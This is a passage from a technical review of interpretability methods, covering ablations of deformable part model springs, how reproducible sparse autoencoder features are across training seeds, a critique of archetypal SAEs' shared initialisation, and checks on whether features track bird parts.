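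Having people detect the parts raised average precision on PASCAL by up to 24 points. Having people judge the parts' spatial arrangement made no consistent difference, whether people or the machine had detected the parts. People also improved the final stage, which discards overlapping detections of the same person. The gain was up to 15 points on PASCAL when they could see the whole photograph and use its context.

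Parikh and Zitnick's result means that people could not do much better than the springs when both had the same marks to work with. This doesn't show that the springs contribute little, because we would expect the same result if they were essential and already worked well. Parikh and Zitnick also never tested a version of the detector that had no way to judge the arrangement of the parts.

Parikh and Zitnick also note that springs could matter more when part detections are weaker, and that they treated the stages as independent, although a DPM can learn its parts and springs together. The workers who marked the parts also did not have to distinguish left limbs from right ones, and for that reason the machine's spatial model failed in some photographs even with almost perfect part detections.

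### How training changes the value of a spring

Removing a spring and failing to learn its stiffness are different changes. Girshick and Malik, in *Training deformable part models with decorrelated features* (2013), tested the second. They had developed a quick training method that computes each filter from the object examples and general statistics of image features, and gives every spring the same low stiffness of 0.01. Starting from this model, they let an ordinary discriminative training step adjust more and more of the parameters. The parts kept the same positions in the training objects throughout. These are the mean scores on PASCAL 2007:

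| What the additional training adjusted | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.0 |
| The constant of each component | 19.4 |
| Constants and springs | 23.0 |
| Constants and the strength of each filter | 23.2 |
| Constants, springs and filter strengths | 24.4 |
| The same, with new filters trained separately | 30.7 |
| All parameters together | 34.5 |

Learned springs were worth 3.6 points when training had adjusted only the constants, but 1.2 points when it had also adjusted the filter strengths. The score formula accounts for some of this overlap. Suppose a part has a filter response $r$ at a distance $x$ from its anchor, and its spring has stiffness $d$. Multiplying the filter by a positive number $\alpha$ gives

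$$\alpha r - d x^2 = \alpha \left( r - \frac{d}{\alpha} x^2 \right).$$

Doubling the filter's strength moves the part to the same place as halving the spring's stiffness, but it also doubles the part's weight in the total score. Training can therefore get some of the effect of a looser spring by strengthening the filter and leaving the spring unchanged. A single figure for "the contribution of learned springs" would not show that the springs' effect depends on the strength of the filters.

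The largest gains came from better filters, which added 6.3 points, and from training all the parameters together, which added another 3.8. For motorbikes and people, joint training added nearly ten points. Because joint training fits the filters and springs to each other, crediting its gain to either one would be arbitrary.

The quick model scored only 18.0, but its part positions were good enough to train a detector that scored 34.5. Evidently, a model can place its parts usefully even if it separates objects from background poorly. Girshick and Malik also gained 0.8 points on the standard DPM by filling the area outside each photograph with average feature values instead of zeros. This padding is not in the score formula, but its effect was close to the smaller of the two figures for learned springs.

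### A piece can be in use and still be replaceable

Most of these experiments trained a new detector after each change. They measured how well a detector performs when trained without a piece, which may differ from the effect of deleting that piece from a finished detector. Zhu and colleagues found a clear example in a bicycle detector with eight templates. The full detector scored 29.7, and one of its templates scored 29.4 on its own, so the other seven added almost nothing at test time. But a detector trained with a single template from the start did much worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the additional templates absorb unusual training examples that would otherwise distort the main template.

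In a trained DPM, the springs affect where the parts go and how much each part adds to the score, so the output depends on them. But a model retrained without springs can recover some of the lost accuracy by using more subcategories. The fact that retraining can partly make up for a missing component is not evidence that the original detector doesn't use it.

How much the parts help also depends on the features beneath them. *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* reports tests on PASCAL 2007 with both HOG features and features from a trained network. With HOG, removing the parts lowered the mean score from 33.7 to 25.2. With network features, a model without parts scored 43.3, and adding eight parts per component raised this only to 44.4. A simpler model scored higher, at 45.2, by replacing each feature value with the highest value within one cell in any direction and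 using no parts.

This rule lets every feature move by one cell without a penalty, much like the free movement that produced most of the gain in 2008. The paper's explanation is that the network's features already behave like parts. For example, one responds to cat heads and another to human faces. The comparison isn't exact, because the HOG models had six components and the network models three, but the difference between a loss of 8.5 points and a gain of 1.1 is large. Adding parts to a detector evidently helps much less when its features already behave like parts.

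A DPM's design document specifies what the program computes, so it can be used to check some results from interpretability methods. If a method's result shows no spring on a part that has one in the formula, the method is wrong. But the formula alone can't confirm or refute a result showing that the spring hardly affects detection. Checking that requires changing the spring, measuring the effect on a stated set of images, and specifying whether the rest of the detector may be retrained.

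## Measuring whether features recur across training runs

Unlike a DPM, whose formula lists its parts, an SAE has a dictionary that depends partly on the random seed. To measure how much, researchers retrain the SAE with a new seed, keeping the network, training data and settings fixed, and look for the old features in the new dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues also gave every run the same activations in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Most research of this kind uses language models, whose features respond to tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than to image patches.

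### Matching two dictionaries

Let $e_i$ be the direction of feature $i$ in one SAE and $e'_j$ the direction of feature $j$ in another, each scaled to length 1, so that their cosine is simply their dot product. The easiest way to look for feature $i$ in the other dictionary is to take its nearest neighbour there:

$$s_i = \max_j \; e_i \cdot e'_j.$$

Several features may have the same nearest neighbour. One-to-one matching prevents this by giving every feature a different partner. If each dictionary has $F$ features, it chooses the pairing $\pi$ with the highest average cosine,

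$$S = \frac{1}{F} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} e_i \cdot e'_{\pi(i)}.$$

There are far too many pairings to try every one, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one efficiently.

Suppose one run has learned "hooked beak" and "straight beak", and another has learned "beak" and "feet". "Hooked beak" has a cosine of 0.8 with "beak" and 0.1 with "feet", while "straight beak" has 0.75 and 0.2. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both features with "beak", so both pass a threshold of 0.7. One-to-one matching pairs "hooked beak" with "beak" and "straight beak" with "feet", because 0.8 + 0.2 is more than 0.1 + 0.75. "Straight beak" counts as missing because its cosine with "feet" is below the threshold.

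In practice, it makes little difference whether features are matched by nearest neighbours or one-to-one. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched from the first method to the second, the two sets of matched features had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical sets. Paulo and Belrose also found almost the same fraction of shared features with both methods. Nearest neighbours take much less computation, while one-to-one matching prevents a single feature from being matched to many.

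The threshold and the vectors to compare need to be chosen with more care. Paulo and Belrose saw two clusters in their matched cosines, one high and one low, which makes a threshold between them less arbitrary. They count a feature as shared only if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. Gerasimov and colleagues apply the 0.7 threshold only to the decoder directions, which is an easier test to pass. Raising the threshold reduced the number of stable features in every type of SAE they tested, but the ranking of the types stayed the same.

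Song and colleagues report the average cosine after one-to-one matching, which they call PW-MCC, and use no threshold. An average of 0.8 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.8, or that 80% of the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the rest have a cosine of 0, so it isn't comparable with "80% of features are shared". They also ignore the sign of the cosine, so two opposite directions count as a perfect match, even though most SAEs can only add a feature, not subtract it.

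Matched features with higher cosine similarity tend to have more similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each feature and rate how similar the explanations of matched features were, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 4.1 for pairs with cosines between 0.34 and 0.58.

### Why a few runs can mislead

With more than two runs, researchers can estimate a reappearance rate for each feature. They choose one run as the anchor, compare it with $N$ others, and count how often a match turns up:

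$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[ \max_j \; e_i \cdot e_j^{(k)} \geq 0.7 \right].$$

The bracket counts as 1 if run $k$ contains a match for feature $i$, and as 0 otherwise.

If the seeds are independent, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a biased coin. When an analyst compares one SAE with four others, a beak feature with a true rate of 0.8 has a 41% chance ($0.8^4$) of reappearing in all four, even though it is missing from a fifth of all runs. Even a feature with a true rate of 0.5 has a 6% chance of doing so, which could affect hundreds of features in a dictionary of thousands. With 95 comparison runs, a feature with a true rate of 0.8 has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of reappearing in at least 95% of them.

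A single pair of runs gives an estimate of the average rate at which features recur, but not of how that rate varies from feature to feature. Paulo and Belrose first trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and found that 42% of the features were shared. They then added seven more seeds. If every feature had the same 42% chance of returning in any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight other runs, but about 35% were. The 42% average therefore combines a large group of features that almost never return with another group that returns very often.

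The lowest overlap Paulo and Belrose found was 30%, between two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on one feedforward layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. The model and the dictionary size both changed, so we can't attribute the drop from 42% to either alone. On Pythia, where they varied one setting at a time, the overlap fell with larger dictionaries and with more active features per token, and it rose with longer training.

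### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, used 64 of them per token, and trained on a billion tokens of web text. They compared the features of one run, the anchor, with those of the other 95. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the comparison runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

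By this definition, 52.2% of the features were stable and 9.8% were unstable. Features reappeared in about 75% of runs on average, so the average for the remaining 38% must have been somewhat over 60%. The split is not exact, since a separate set of experiments on several models and layers found 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size.

Unstable features are active on fewer tokens (0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable ones) and mostly respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically written explanations of 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones. For example, one unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tor", while a stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable.

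To test how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues set the entries of randomly chosen features to zero and measured the damage in two ways. One is the loss of explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The other is the effect on GPT-2 itself. They replaced the activations at layer 7 with the damaged reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token.

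They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage by both measures. An interpretation that relies mainly on stable features therefore covers most of what this SAE reconstructs and most of what GPT-2 needs from it to predict text. However, a rare feature can still matter on the few inputs that activate it, and an average over all tokens would hardly show this.

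Another experiment suggests that features with low reappearance rates help with reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After a little more training, it had nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary SAE and far fewer unstable features. But during that training, some of its features moved towards directions that reappear less often, evidently because this improved the reconstruction. The method also requires several complete training runs to produce one dictionary.

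Longer training doesn't remove the instability. When the researchers varied the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

They also repeated the experiment on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, using the same SAE settings. Across a wide range of thresholds, the stable share fell sharply and most features were unstable. Automatic explanations of these features could still score highly, as in the earlier work on random networks. The stability in the trained network must therefore depend on something GPT-2 acquired in training, though this could include general statistics of its activations as well as the features it uses.

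### Different axes in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the instability to the choice of axes within a shared subspace. To test this, they first measured how many dimensions the unstable features occupy, using the effective rank,

$$ER = \exp\Big( -\sum_k p_k \log p_k \Big).$$

Here $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the matrix of feature directions, divided by the sum of all the singular values. The singular values measure how far the directions extend along each of their main axes. If the directions extend equally along ten axes and not at all along any others, the effective rank is 10.

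GPT-2's activation space has 768 dimensions. In samples of equal size, the unstable features had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, and the stable ones about 620. The main axes of the unstable features in one run described the unstable features in another run almost as well as that run's own axes did. Two runs can cover the same 450-dimensional subspace with different axes and have hardly any pair of features between the two runs that reaches a cosine of 0.7.

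But 450 dimensions is more than half of the whole space, so even a randomly chosen subspace of that size would capture about 59% of the squared length of an average vector. Only overlap above that level is evidence that the runs share a region.

A synthetic test shows that the mechanism can produce instability. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 feature directions in a 32-dimensional space. They drew 80 freely, calling these full-rank, and confined the other 20, the low-rank features, to a single plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the full-rank features almost perfectly with every seed, but the low-rank features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As groups, the features the SAEs learned for the plane still overlapped between runs more than expected by chance.

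However, a different choice of axes within the plane can't fully explain the low rate. With four evenly spaced directions, every direction in a plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, which is close enough to pass the 0.7 threshold. If the SAEs had spread 20 features around the plane, nearly all would have had a match. The learned features probably clustered together or pointed partly out of the plane, in ways that differed between runs.

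The activations did contain information about the 20 missing directions. Gerasimov and colleagues took examples with exactly one active unstable feature, subtracted the contributions of the features the SAE had recovered, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres were closer to the true directions than the SAE's features were. The procedure requires knowing how many directions to look for, so they present it as a diagnostic rather than a training method. They also caution that the synthetic test doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

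An analyst would therefore compare the subspace that several beak features span, rather than each feature alone. A claim about that subspace could hold in both runs even if a claim about "hooked beak" alone would hold only in the first.

### Whether TopK makes features less stable

Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than ReLU SAEs, which are trained with a sparsity penalty. On GPT-2, the difference remained when both types used similar numbers of active features. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M, where TopK and a close variant had the highest agreement of the seven types they tested, with an average matched cosine of about 0.80.

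The GPT-2 results of Gerasimov and colleagues side with Paulo and Belrose:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAEs are more stable but reconstruct the activations less well at similar sparsity. The ReLU SAE needs 91 active features to nearly match the explained variance that TopK reaches with 32. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, comes close to TopK in explained variance and has about a third as many unstable features.

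Several differences in method could explain why Song and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They used another model and measured an average cosine instead of a share of features. They also tried many settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest agreement, so their figures don't show what an analyst would get from ordinary settings.

Rare features also lower the average similarity between runs. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, the average cosine similarity between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent. Their ReLU SAE had more features that were rarely active, and these lowered its average.

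*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types on GPT-2 at several dictionary sizes, with three seeds per setting. The table gives the average matched cosine and the number of "dead" features (those almost never active) in the ReLU SAE.

| Features in dictionary | Active per token | ReLU | TopK | Dead ReLU features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | about 32 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 6 |
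| 3,072 | about 128 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 6,144 | about 32 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 845 |
| 12,288 | about 32 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 7,243 |

ReLU features agree better across runs in small dictionaries, and TopK features agree better where many of the ReLU features are dead. This makes sense because training barely changes the direction of a feature that is never active, so a dead feature stays close to its random starting direction and is unlikely to match anything in another run. Neither type is therefore more stable in general, and a comparison should report how many features are dead along with agreement.

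Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for TopK. Suppose every activation is a sum of $k$ features, no two different codes with $k$ entries produce the same activation, and training reaches zero error on suitable data. Then any two runs must find the same dictionary, except for the order and scale of its features. The theorem relies on a special set of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ examples, which is already 940,800 for 16 features with three active at a time. That many examples is sufficient but not necessary, since TopK recovered the features well from the paper's artificial data, which had only 50,000. The zero-error condition is a bigger obstacle for real networks. In the GPT-2 experiments, even the TopK SAE with 64 active features left more than a tenth of the variance unexplained.

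### What dictionary size does to agreement

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with dictionaries of different sizes and also trained a "meta-SAE", which takes another SAE's feature directions as input instead of a network's activations. They found that, in language models, a larger SAE's features are often combinations of features that a smaller SAE learned separately, as a "blue square" feature would combine "blue" and "square".

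Dictionary size also affects how well agreement between runs reflects recovery of the true features. Song and colleagues created artificial data with 80 true features and trained SAEs with 160 features on it. The average cosine with the true features was 0.95, but the average cosine between runs was only 0.77. With the spare features, different runs could learn different, equally good versions of the same true feature. In a second test, they trained SAEs with 80 features on data with 800 true ones, and the average cosine was 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs. Disagreement between runs can therefore mean that the dictionary is either too large or too small.

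In real networks, a larger dictionary can either raise or lower the share of unstable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, that share fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. A stability figure therefore applies only to the dictionary size, layer and model it was measured on, and someone who plans to use a different size has to measure it again.

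### Vision dictionaries

The results described so far all come from language models or artificial data. Choi and colleagues also measured agreement on two vision networks, DINOv2 and CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. They trained the SAEs on about 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection, using the vectors of the patches and of the whole images. The seed controlled the order of the data as well as the starting weights. These are the average matched cosines for TopK SAEs with 32 active features:

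| Features in dictionary | CLIP | DINOv2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 6,144 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 12,288 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In small dictionaries, agreement is about as high on the vision networks as on GPT-2. As the dictionary grows, agreement drops steeply on the vision networks but hardly changes on GPT-2. Dead features can't be the general cause, because the CLIP dictionaries had none. The amount of data may explain the drop. The photographs provide about 250 million vectors for CLIP, half as many as the 500 million tokens for GPT-2, and neighbouring patches often show much the same thing. Whatever the cause, someone who looks for beak features in a large vision dictionary can't assume agreement as high as researchers have measured on language models.

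Whether ReLU or TopK gives better agreement between training runs also depends on the number of active features. On CLIP with 3,072 features, TopK scores higher when 32 are active (0.80 against 0.74), and ReLU scores higher when about 128 are active (0.77 against 0.65).

Choi and colleagues suspect that the encoder causes part of the instability. It has to compute the code in one step and often misses the best code for the current dictionary. Training then adjusts the dictionary to fit these imperfect codes. Their alternative, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a step-by-step search for a good sparse code for each input. It then recalculates the strengths of the chosen features without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise make them too small. It also penalises features that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

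On CLIP, with 12,288 features and about 128 active, ConSDL had an average matched cosine of 0.78, compared with 0.56 for TopK. ConSDL explained somewhat less of the variance (0.92 against 0.96) and took about ten times as long to train per vector. Other methods for stabilising vision dictionaries, such as archetypal SAEs, tie the features to the training data, and this constraint may itself produce the agreement.

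These experiments also show that duplicate features can inflate the average cosine. On CLIP, ConSDL scored 0.78 with the penalty on similar features and 0.85 without it, but without the penalty, 5,564 of its 12,288 features were near-duplicates of others. When each run contains many copies of the same few directions, the copies are easy to match across runs. After Choi and colleagues removed the duplicates, the higher score fell to 0.78.

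In further tests on artificial data, across 16 settings and seven methods, runs that agreed more with each other also tended to recover more of the true dictionary, with a correlation of 0.90. MP-SAE was a clear exception in the hardest setting, which had 12,288 true features, some far more common than others. This method chooses its active features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. Its runs had an average matched cosine of 0.60 with each other but only 0.19 with the true features. The best match among 12,288 random directions would reach about 0.14.

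About 2,200 of its features were near-duplicates, which probably explains some of the agreement. Comparing activations would have revealed the problem without access to the true features, because the activation strengths of matched features had an average correlation of only 0.05 between runs. MP-SAE had a milder form of the same mismatch on DINOv2, with an average cosine of 0.78 and an activation correlation of 0.31 in the largest dictionary.

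## Ruling out agreement that the set-up guarantees

Two training runs can end with the same features just because they started with them. Suppose both begin with a feature close to the average activation of beak patches, and training hardly moves it. The two final dictionaries then contain almost identical beak features, even though neither run had to learn its own. DPM training has a similar weakness, because its placement rule starts every run with nearly the same parts. In SAEs, the problem was discovered in a method designed to make vision features more stable.

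### Features as mixtures of real activations

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 with four seeds and found an average matched cosine of only about 0.5. In a blog post, *Archetypal SAEs* (2025), they compare this to retraining an SAE a day later and finding almost half of its concepts replaced. They attribute the instability to the fact that features in an ordinary SAE can point anywhere, even far from any activation the network produces. A feature's final direction may then depend heavily on its initial one, and intervening on the feature may not trigger anything meaningful in the network.

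Their archetypal SAE therefore builds every feature from real activations:

$$D = WA.$$

Each row of $A$ is an activation vector and each row of $D$ is a feature. The weights in each row of $W$ are never negative and add up to 1, so every feature is a weighted average of activations. With only two activations, (4, 0) and (0, 4), weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give the feature (1, 3). Other weights give other points on the line between the two activations, so no feature can be (4, 4).

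DINOv2 produces over 250 million patch vectors from the ImageNet photographs, far too many for $W$ to have a weight for each. Fel and colleagues replaced them with 32,000 centroids $C$, which are the averages of groups of similar activations found by k-means clustering. Because averages do not reach the outer edge of the data, they also introduced a relaxed version,

$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where $\Lambda$ gives each feature a small correction of limited length. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ and leaves the centroids alone.

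On DINOv2, with 2,000 features, the relaxed archetypal SAE had an average matched cosine of 0.927 between runs, compared with 0.542 for an ordinary TopK SAE. The two explained almost the same share of the variance, 89.3% and 89.5%. An older method, convex matrix factorisation, was just as stable at 0.933 but explained only 55.5%. The archetypal SAE therefore seemed to be as stable as the older methods while reconstructing the data much better.

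Fel and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between two archetypal dictionaries with $k$ features each. If their data matrices $A$ and $A'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\|D - D'\| \le \sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{k}\,\min(\|A\|, \|A'\|).$$

With identical data, $\varepsilon$ is zero but the second term remains. Any two dictionaries made of averages of the same activations satisfy this bound, however different they are, so the bound doesn't show that two runs will converge. The evidence for stability comes from the experiments.

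### What happens when the starting dictionaries differ

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that these runs all started from the same dictionary. In the pseudocode that Fel and colleagues published, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so each feature starts as the centroid with the same index. All runs use the same centroids, so the distance between their dictionaries is exactly zero before training, and training can only increase it.

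Brzozowski and Chung use "stability" for agreement between runs at the end of training and "stabilisation" for runs that start apart and move towards a common solution. Runs that share a starting point can be stable without any stabilisation, so only stabilisation is evidence that the data and the network, rather than the starting point, determine the features.

They trained SAEs on DINOv2 patches with and without the archetypal constraint, and with and without the shared start, to separate the two possible causes. They report distance as 1 minus the average matched cosine, so lower values mean closer agreement.

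| SAE on DINOv2 patches | Distance between runs | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Archetypal without its constraint, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 |

Giving an ordinary SAE the shared start lowered the distance between runs from 0.433 to 0.068, with almost no loss of explained variance. With the same start, runs under the archetypal constraint ended further apart, at 0.243. An archetypal SAE without its constraint is an ordinary SAE that starts from centroids, so the last two rows describe the same computation and don't independently confirm each other.

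The pattern was the same on layer 6 of the language model Pythia-160M. The distance was 0.200 for the ordinary SAE with a random start, 0.170 for the archetypal SAE and 0.112 for the ordinary SAE with the shared start. The constraint again lowered explained variance, from 0.914 without it to 0.758 with it.

The vision test was small. It followed a public demonstration notebook by Fel and colleagues, which uses only photographs of rabbits. The test's SAEs explained much less of the variance than those in the original paper. The archetypal SAE in the notebook was also much less stable than the published one, whose similarity of 0.927 corresponds to a distance of 0.073. The exact distances may not hold for full-size dictionaries. The table has no row for an archetypal SAE with independent starts.

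Brzozowski and Chung ran that test on Pythia. They trained pairs of SAEs with 4,096 features on 50 million tokens. Every 100 steps, they measured the distance from each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run. With the shared start, the distance between archetypal runs stayed at about zero throughout. With random starting weights, they began about 0.88 apart, which is roughly what unrelated directions would give in 768 dimensions, and ended about 0.35 apart. Ordinary TopK runs also started far apart but ended about 0.17 apart.

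So archetypal SAEs do stabilise to some extent, but less than ordinary ones in this test, even though they had the advantage that both runs built their features from the same centroids. But there were only as many centroids as features, whereas Fel and colleagues used 32,000 centroids for 2,000 features, which gave each feature more room to move. Brzozowski and Chung did not try other settings, and they acknowledge that longer training might change which type is more stable.

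### How a common mean makes features look alike

Brzozowski and Chung found another source of false agreement in the cosine itself. Take two perpendicular directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), whose cosine is 0. Now add the same mean, (0, 0, 3), to both. The results are (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), and their cosine is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 3}{\sqrt{10} \times \sqrt{10}} = 0.9.$$

Even two opposite directions, (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), would have a cosine of 0.8 after the same addition. The large common part hides the differences. Subtracting the mean first, called centring, removes the problem.

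Activations in real networks have such a mean. On DINOv2, the average cosine between pairs of centroids was 0.298 before centring and −0.001 after it. On Pythia, it fell from 0.362 to 0.002. The mean particularly affects archetypal SAEs because their weights add up to 1, so every mixture of uncentred activations contains the whole mean. In an ordinary SAE, the decoder bias can represent the mean, and the features can point in other directions.

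It is uncertain how much this contributed to the published score of 0.927. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the activations, which includes subtracting the mean. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying code library, and conclude that the reported figures lack the correction. But the published table may have been produced with different code. The objection about the shared start holds either way, because Brzozowski and Chung centred the activations in their own tests.

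### Checks before reporting agreement

Anyone who wants to know whether a beak feature recurs for a good reason can run these checks in order:

1. List every random choice and whether it varies between runs. The list should include the starting dictionary, the starting encoder, the order of the data and anything computed beforehand, such as centroids. Fel and colleagues varied the data order and the encoder's starting weights, but not the starting dictionary, so their results aren't comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who did vary it.
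2. Plot the distance between the dictionaries from step zero. A curve that starts high and falls shows convergence. If it starts at zero, the final distance only measures how far the runs have drifted apart.
3. Centre the activations before clustering, training or comparing anything. Li does this for SAEs on DINOv2 and SigLIP, another vision network.
4. Swap the starting points. Give the ordinary SAE the special start, and give the new method independent random ones. If the agreement follows the start, the new method did not cause it. When the start comes from k-means, it also makes sense to compute new centroids for each run, preferably from different images.

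It also helps to include comparisons that ought to fail. Li's test ablates a feature and its match from another seed, and counts a pass when the two ablations change the network's output in nearly the same way. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. None passed when the second SAE kept its random starting directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. The shuffled matches are the cleaner control, because the SAEs with random directions also reconstructed the activations less well and used more features at a time. These results make it unlikely that the test passes pairs automatically. Gerasimov and colleagues used the untrained GPT-2 for a similar purpose.

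### Aligned training as a rival remedy

Brzozowski and Chung have their own method for making features more stable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrain the relation between the encoder and the decoder instead of tying features to data. If $w_i$ is the row of encoder weights for feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, aligned training requires that

$$w_i \cdot d_i = 1.$$

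A case with a single feature and no biases shows why. If an activation is $5d$, the encoder should return 5. It computes $w \cdot 5d$, which equals 5 only if $w \cdot d = 1$. In ordinary SAEs, this product is close to 1 for many features but near zero for others. In one SAE on a Pythia model, features with a higher product also tended to have closer counterparts in a second, larger SAE, with a correlation of 0.65.

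To enforce the rule, training adjusts a free vector $a_i$ and computes the encoder row from it:

$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\, d_i.$$

For example, if $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $a = (1, 0)$, then $a \cdot d = 0.6$. The formula adds $0.4d$ to $a$ and gives $w = (1.24, 0.32)$, whose dot product with $d$ is 1. The method adds no settings for the analyst to choose.

On the language model Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 features, aligned TopK SAEs were closer to each other than ordinary ones throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung plot this over the whole run, as they recommend in their critique, but give no figure for the size of the improvement. They tested the method on two language models but no vision network. Aligned training also nearly eliminated dead features, which raises average agreement even if the remaining features are no more stable. A comparison limited to active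 features would separate the two effects.

Brzozowski and Chung therefore have an interest in archetypal SAEs failing, and they cite their own critique when they present aligned training as an alternative. That interest is a reason to want their distances independently replicated. It matters less for the shared start, which anyone can confirm from the pseudocode in the original paper. Fel and colleagues had apparently not published a reply by early December 2026.

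### What survives the critique

An ordinary SAE that starts from centroids gives nearly the same dictionary each time and reconstructs the activations about as well as one with a random start. A fixed start is therefore useful to a team that needs to rebuild a dictionary and keep its feature labels. But when every run has the same fixed start, a recurring beak feature isn't evidence about DINOv2.

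Keeping features close to real activations may also be worthwhile whether or not it makes them more stable, a possibility that Brzozowski and Chung leave open. Fel and colleagues measured the distance from each feature to the nearest real activation, as 1 minus the cosine, and got an average of 0.060 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.551 for TopK. This difference follows largely from the design, and a common mean could also inflate it.

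Their comparison with image classifiers is more informative, because nothing in the constraint refers to classes. For each class, they found the feature whose direction was most similar to the weights that the classifier's last layer uses to recognise that class. With 32,000 features, the average similarity on a ResNet classifier was 0.31 for TopK and 0.62 for the most relaxed archetypal SAE. On ConvNeXt, the averages were 0.17 and 0.56. With 512 features on ConvNeXt, however, the same archetypal SAE scored 0.12, below TopK's 0.17. Archetypal SAEs also did better at separating the objects in artificial collages. Neither experiment included an ordinary SAE that started from centroids, so the advantage could come from starting at centroids, the constraint or both.

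*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why mixtures might suit networks like DINOv2. In these networks, a component called an attention head updates each patch with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the patches, using weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Each head's output is therefore the kind of mixture that the archetypal constraint assumes. But a layer adds up the outputs of several heads and processes them further, and the vectors being mixed are not k-means centroids. The argument makes the prior plausible without showing that any particular feature is right.

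The same paper, published before the critique, repeats the claim that the constraint makes dictionaries reproducible, but some of its findings do not rely on that claim. In a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2, Fel, Wang and colleagues found features that are active everywhere in a photograph except on the object. When they masked the object, such as a rabbit, the feature's activity in the background disappeared. This shows that the feature depends on the object, even if a dictionary trained from an independent start might not contain that feature.

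## Checking that a feature stays on the same object part

A feature that appears in every independently started run may still respond to the beak on one bird and the feet on another. Checking for this requires photographs in which people have marked the parts. The standard collection is CUB-200-2011, which covers 200 bird species and uses points to label 15 parts, including the beak, the crown and the left and right wings. These points can be used to test whether a feature means "beak". If it does, the places where it responds most strongly should be close to a beak label.

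### Networks that compare parts

The most widely used scores come from research on part-prototype networks, the image classifiers with learned part templates that Huang and colleagues tested. The first, ProtoPNet (2019), computes a grid of vectors from a photograph and compares each one with learned vectors called prototypes. Each species has its own prototypes, usually ten. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any vector in the grid, and each species' score is a weighted sum of the activations.

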